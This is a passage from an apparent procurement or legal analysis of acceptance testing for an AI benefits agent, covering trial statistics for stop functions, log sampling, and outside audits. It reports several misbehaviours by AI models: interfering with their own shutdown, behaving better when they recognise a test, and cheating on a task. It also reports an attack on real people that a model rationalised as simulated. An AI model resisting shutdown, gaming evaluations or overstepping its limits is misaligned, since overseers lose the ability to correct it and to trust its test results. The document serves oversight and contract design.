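A test that protects the buyer can reject a good product. An agent that fails to stop in 1 of every 1,000 attempts has a tenth of the failure rate allowed by a limit of 1 in 100, but it passes a 299-trial test only about 74% of the time, since 0.999²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.74. To have a 95% chance of passing, it would have to fail no more than about once in 5,800 attempts. The proportions are the same for the larger tests. Suppliers will probably raise their prices to cover this risk, or run long tests of their own before tender. The agency should welcome such testing.

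The agency could reduce the risk by allowing one failure in a longer test. With 473 trials and at most one failure, it would still have 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100, and the agent that fails once in 1,000 attempts would pass about 92% of the time. But the parties would have to choose this version before the first trial. If they switched to it after a failure, a bad system would get a second chance to pass, and the confidence would fall below 95%.

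Allowing a failure makes more sense for work that involves human judgment than for a stop function. When a stop trial fails, engineers can usually identify a specific fault to repair from the recording, and an agency would have trouble explaining later why it accepted a fault that was recorded on video.

### Very low failure rates

Testing cannot establish that a stop function will practically never fail. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered the failure rates that designers of aircraft controls aim for, around one failure in a billion hours. By the same formula, demonstrating such a rate with 95% confidence would take about three billion hours without a failure, which is roughly 340,000 years, or 340 years with a thousand copies running side by side.

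Butler and Finelli also rejected the common shortcut of building two versions of a program and multiplying their failure rates. That works only if the versions fail independently, and testing cannot confirm independence at such low rates either. The draft's stop function raises the same issue because it uses two mechanisms, revoking credentials and halting processes. If each fails once in 1,000 attempts and the causes are unrelated, both will fail together once in a million attempts. If one network fault can block both, they could fail together as often as once in 1,000. The team should therefore disable each mechanism in turn and test the other alone.

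According to Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, a system that has run for some time without failing has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing, if testers know nothing else about it. After 2,995 stops without a failure, the agency could reasonably expect the next 20 to work, but it would have only about even odds of another 2,995 without a failure.

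A benefits agency can accept one failed stop in 1,000 because it rarely presses the stop button and can recover many wrong payments. That rate may be far too high for a weapon, and the buyer would need mathematical proof or a very simple physical switch as well as trials.

### Sampling the logs

The same arithmetic applies to records. If a reviewer correctly reconstructs 299 randomly chosen decisions from the logs, the agency can be 95% confident that the logs would fail for fewer than 1 decision in 100. The reviewer's account is correct if it matches the bank's payment record and the claimant's file, which the reviewer doesn't see beforehand.

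The team should draw the sample from the claims the agency received and the payments the bank made, never from the logs. A sample of the logs cannot include a decision that the software failed to record, as happened with some of the Horizon transactions.

A random sample will also contain few of the decisions that matter most. If officials reverse 2% of decisions, a sample of 299 will include only about six reversals. The team should take separate samples of reversed decisions, interrupted decisions and decisions that the supplier's engineers changed. If 59 cases sampled from one of these groups contain no failures, that rules out a failure rate of 1 in 20 or higher for that group.

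Reviewers are expensive, and at 20 minutes a decision, 299 reconstructions take about 100 hours, compared with 20 hours for 59. Reviewers also make mistakes, so the agency could let a second person attempt any failed reconstruction without seeing the first reviewer's notes, and count a failure only if both fail. This gives the supplier some protection against reviewer error, but the rule has to be in the contract before testing starts.

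### Controls outside the model

Revoking the agent's credentials (the passwords and keys that let it reach the bank and the agency's records) and halting its processes (its running programs) don't require the model to do anything. Engineers can list the ways these controls might fail, such as a bank connection that stays open for ten minutes after the agency revokes its key, or a helper agent with a key of its own, then cause each fault deliberately and observe the result. They can also read the controls' code, which works the same way during a test as on any other day. An agency can therefore test these controls much as it would test a circuit breaker.

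Testers can only sample the model's own disposition to comply, however, because nobody can list every situation that might affect it. This disposition includes whether the model winds up its work when told to, reports honestly what it did, and leaves a reversed decision alone instead of approving the same claim under a new number. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute, says that developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended. In tests, some models have interfered with their own shutdown.

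Outside controls such as revoking the agent's credentials can't cancel a payment it has already scheduled inside the bank's own system. The agency should therefore not give the agent any account that can schedule actions the stop command can't cancel. A stop command also helps only if someone sees a reason to use it, and people may not notice the agent's bad decisions if its summaries are plausible.

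AISI interviewed 25 experts for a report that it summarises in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* They were divided on whether monitoring an AI system's actions, with safeguards such as blocking or rolling back suspicious ones, will be enough to prevent harm. This approach looks more promising for a benefits agent, whose harmful actions mostly pass through a payment system and a mailroom, than for an agent with broad internet access.

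### Models that recognise tests

Sampling a model's disposition works only if the model behaves the same in tests as in use. In a UK AI Security Institute test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A model that considers whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily behave differently. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that Anthropic linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts from its automated audits, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But the company gave little or no estimate of whether that awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

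A small experiment on a related model, Fable 5.2, suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave the model a task on which it could cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment took a couple of days and used one artificial task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

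An agent that recognises tests could pass an acceptance test even if it fails too often in use. Suppose it always complies when it recognises a test, fails 2% of the time when it doesn't, and recognises 96% of tests. Only about 12 of 299 trials would then measure its ordinary behaviour. The agent would have a 79% chance of passing all 299, although its failure rate in use is twice the limit of 1 in 100. Twelve trials without a failure can rule out only failure rates above about 22%.

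The agency would do better to compare tests with real work than to add more trials of the same kind, which would be expensive. While clerks are still approving every payment under paragraph (g), the agency can count the agent's errors on live claims, then submit similar old claims as a test. If the agent made 10 errors in 1,000 test claims and 30 in 1,000 live ones, chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. The supplier could reply that the live claims were harder, so the team should match the two sets for type and difficulty before drawing conclusions.

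A supplier may also argue that a failed test shouldn't count because the model thought the situation wasn't real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, give a good reason to reject this argument. During a security evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 attempted to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. When the researchers simulated the incident, the model frequently reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Under paragraph (e) of the draft, a late payment is a failure whatever the model believed.

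### Whether hidden behaviour is a latent defect

If an AI agent behaves well in every acceptance test and badly afterwards, the agency will want to call the fault a latent defect, because acceptance does not bar claims for latent defects. No published decision appears to apply the Herley elements to an AI model. The parties would probably argue most about whether the defect existed at acceptance and whether the agency could have found it with reasonable care.

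The agency could start with the clutches in Keco, which failed only after running longer than the test required. A model's tendency to behave differently when nobody is testing it is present in its weights at acceptance, and the weights stay the same until the supplier changes them. The agency could also argue that it had no realistic way to find the fault. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. If a developer that can examine its own model's internals is unsure how common the problem is, reasonable care can hardly require a benefits agency to find it.

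The supplier could use the same document to argue that the danger was public. AISI and Anthropic had both published warnings that models recognise tests, so the agency knew that a clean result might not predict behaviour in use. The supplier could add that peralice found a large difference in a few days' work, and that an agency can ask its testers to run a similar comparison, much as the government in Herley could have used its laboratory. Finally, if the contract required only that the agent pass certain tests, an agent that passed them met the contract, and there may be no defect.

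The agency seems to have the better argument about a specific fault. It could have known that models sometimes behave differently in tests without knowing that this agent approves claims without checking income when it detects no monitoring. But the supplier's argument will get stronger as comparisons between tests and live use become cheaper and more customary, and an agency that never made one would be in a weak position. The supplier could also say that the defect didn't exist at acceptance if the behaviour appeared only after the agency connected the agent to a new database.

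Paragraph (i) is meant to avoid this argument through the exception that lets a contract provide otherwise. The agency would have to prove only that performance in use was materially worse, and should define "materially" in advance, for example as an error rate more than twice that of the accepted test. The term is hard on a supplier that uses another company's model, because the supplier can't retrain the model or inspect its internals. It could still switch models or add its own checks, but it might reasonably ask for a cap on its costs. The disclosure duty is less demanding. If the supplier knew that the model behaved differently in tests and concealed this, the agency might also be able to rely on the exception for fraud.

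### Repeat acceptance after updates

Under paragraph (h), clean trials of an old Version don't count towards a new one. A new model may start more helper agents or use its tools in a different order, so an unchanged stop function could face conditions that nobody has tested. The stop and override trials are automatic. At 30 seconds each, they would take about two days in sequence, or a few hours on ten copies of the system. Reconstruction takes people's time, so the draft reduces the reconstruction sample when the model stays the same.

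Frequent updates increase the supplier's risk. An agent that fails to stop once in 10,000 attempts has a 74% chance of passing a test of 2,995 trials, but only about a 3% chance of passing 12 such tests in a row, one each month. The buyer's risk also grows, much as it does when a supplier keeps resubmitting a bad version. If every monthly Version failed once in 1,000 attempts, there would be a 46% chance that at least one of the 12 passed. Both sides therefore have a reason to prefer fewer, larger updates, which conflicts with the usual advice to release software often. An agency might compromise by letting the supplier update screens and reports freely while holding changes to the model for a quarterly test.

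The draft requires the supplier to keep the accepted Version running in the meantime, but a supplier may depend on a developer that withdraws old models on its own schedule. Such a supplier would need a matching promise from the developer, or a second model that has already passed the acceptance tests.

### Evidence from outside evaluators

Most agencies can't investigate a model's disposition themselves, so they might rely on organisations that specialise in it. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, has published several reviews of Anthropic. In one, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment low as of July. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on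 safeguards or alignment training, and they called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

This evidence is useful to a buyer because it suggests that a more capable model might not deserve the same confidence. But it has clear limits. Jurkovic and her colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, although it made no redactions and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

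METR's access has since improved. In mid-October Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same internal access as its own risk team, and Anthropic has no veto over their published risk analysis, as 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. But the company can still withhold confidential details. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could state their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. That plausibly justifies keeping the evidence from competitors, but not from a contracting officer who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

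An evaluation may also cover a different version from the one for sale. METR's (2026) summary, published on November 9, reports observations from September 23 of an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2. An agency using such a report for acceptance would have to ask what had changed since then. The evaluation was also about the model's ability to do AI research, which has little bearing on whether a benefits agent stops when told to.

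Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, doubts that the field is ready for audits. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies rarely make safety claims that others can cleanly verify. For example, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluator METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. A threshold that leaves such doubt would make a poor acceptance criterion. A requirement such as "No payment later than two seconds after the stop command" is easier to audit, and an ordinary software laboratory could do it.

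The White House accord that leading AI companies signed on September 29, 2026 included independent audits among its voluntary safety measures (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). In December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. The controls are supposed to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways" (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*), which matters for a stop function that depends on limiting an agent's access. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

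The companies will choose these auditors, and the accord doesn't give a benefits agency any right to their findings. The agency could require the full text of the latest audit report, rather than a public summary, as a deliverable due before the acceptance tests. If the supplier builds on another company's model and can't obtain the report, it should have to disclose that in its bid. With the report, the test team could spend more time comparing the agent's behaviour in tests with its work on live claims.
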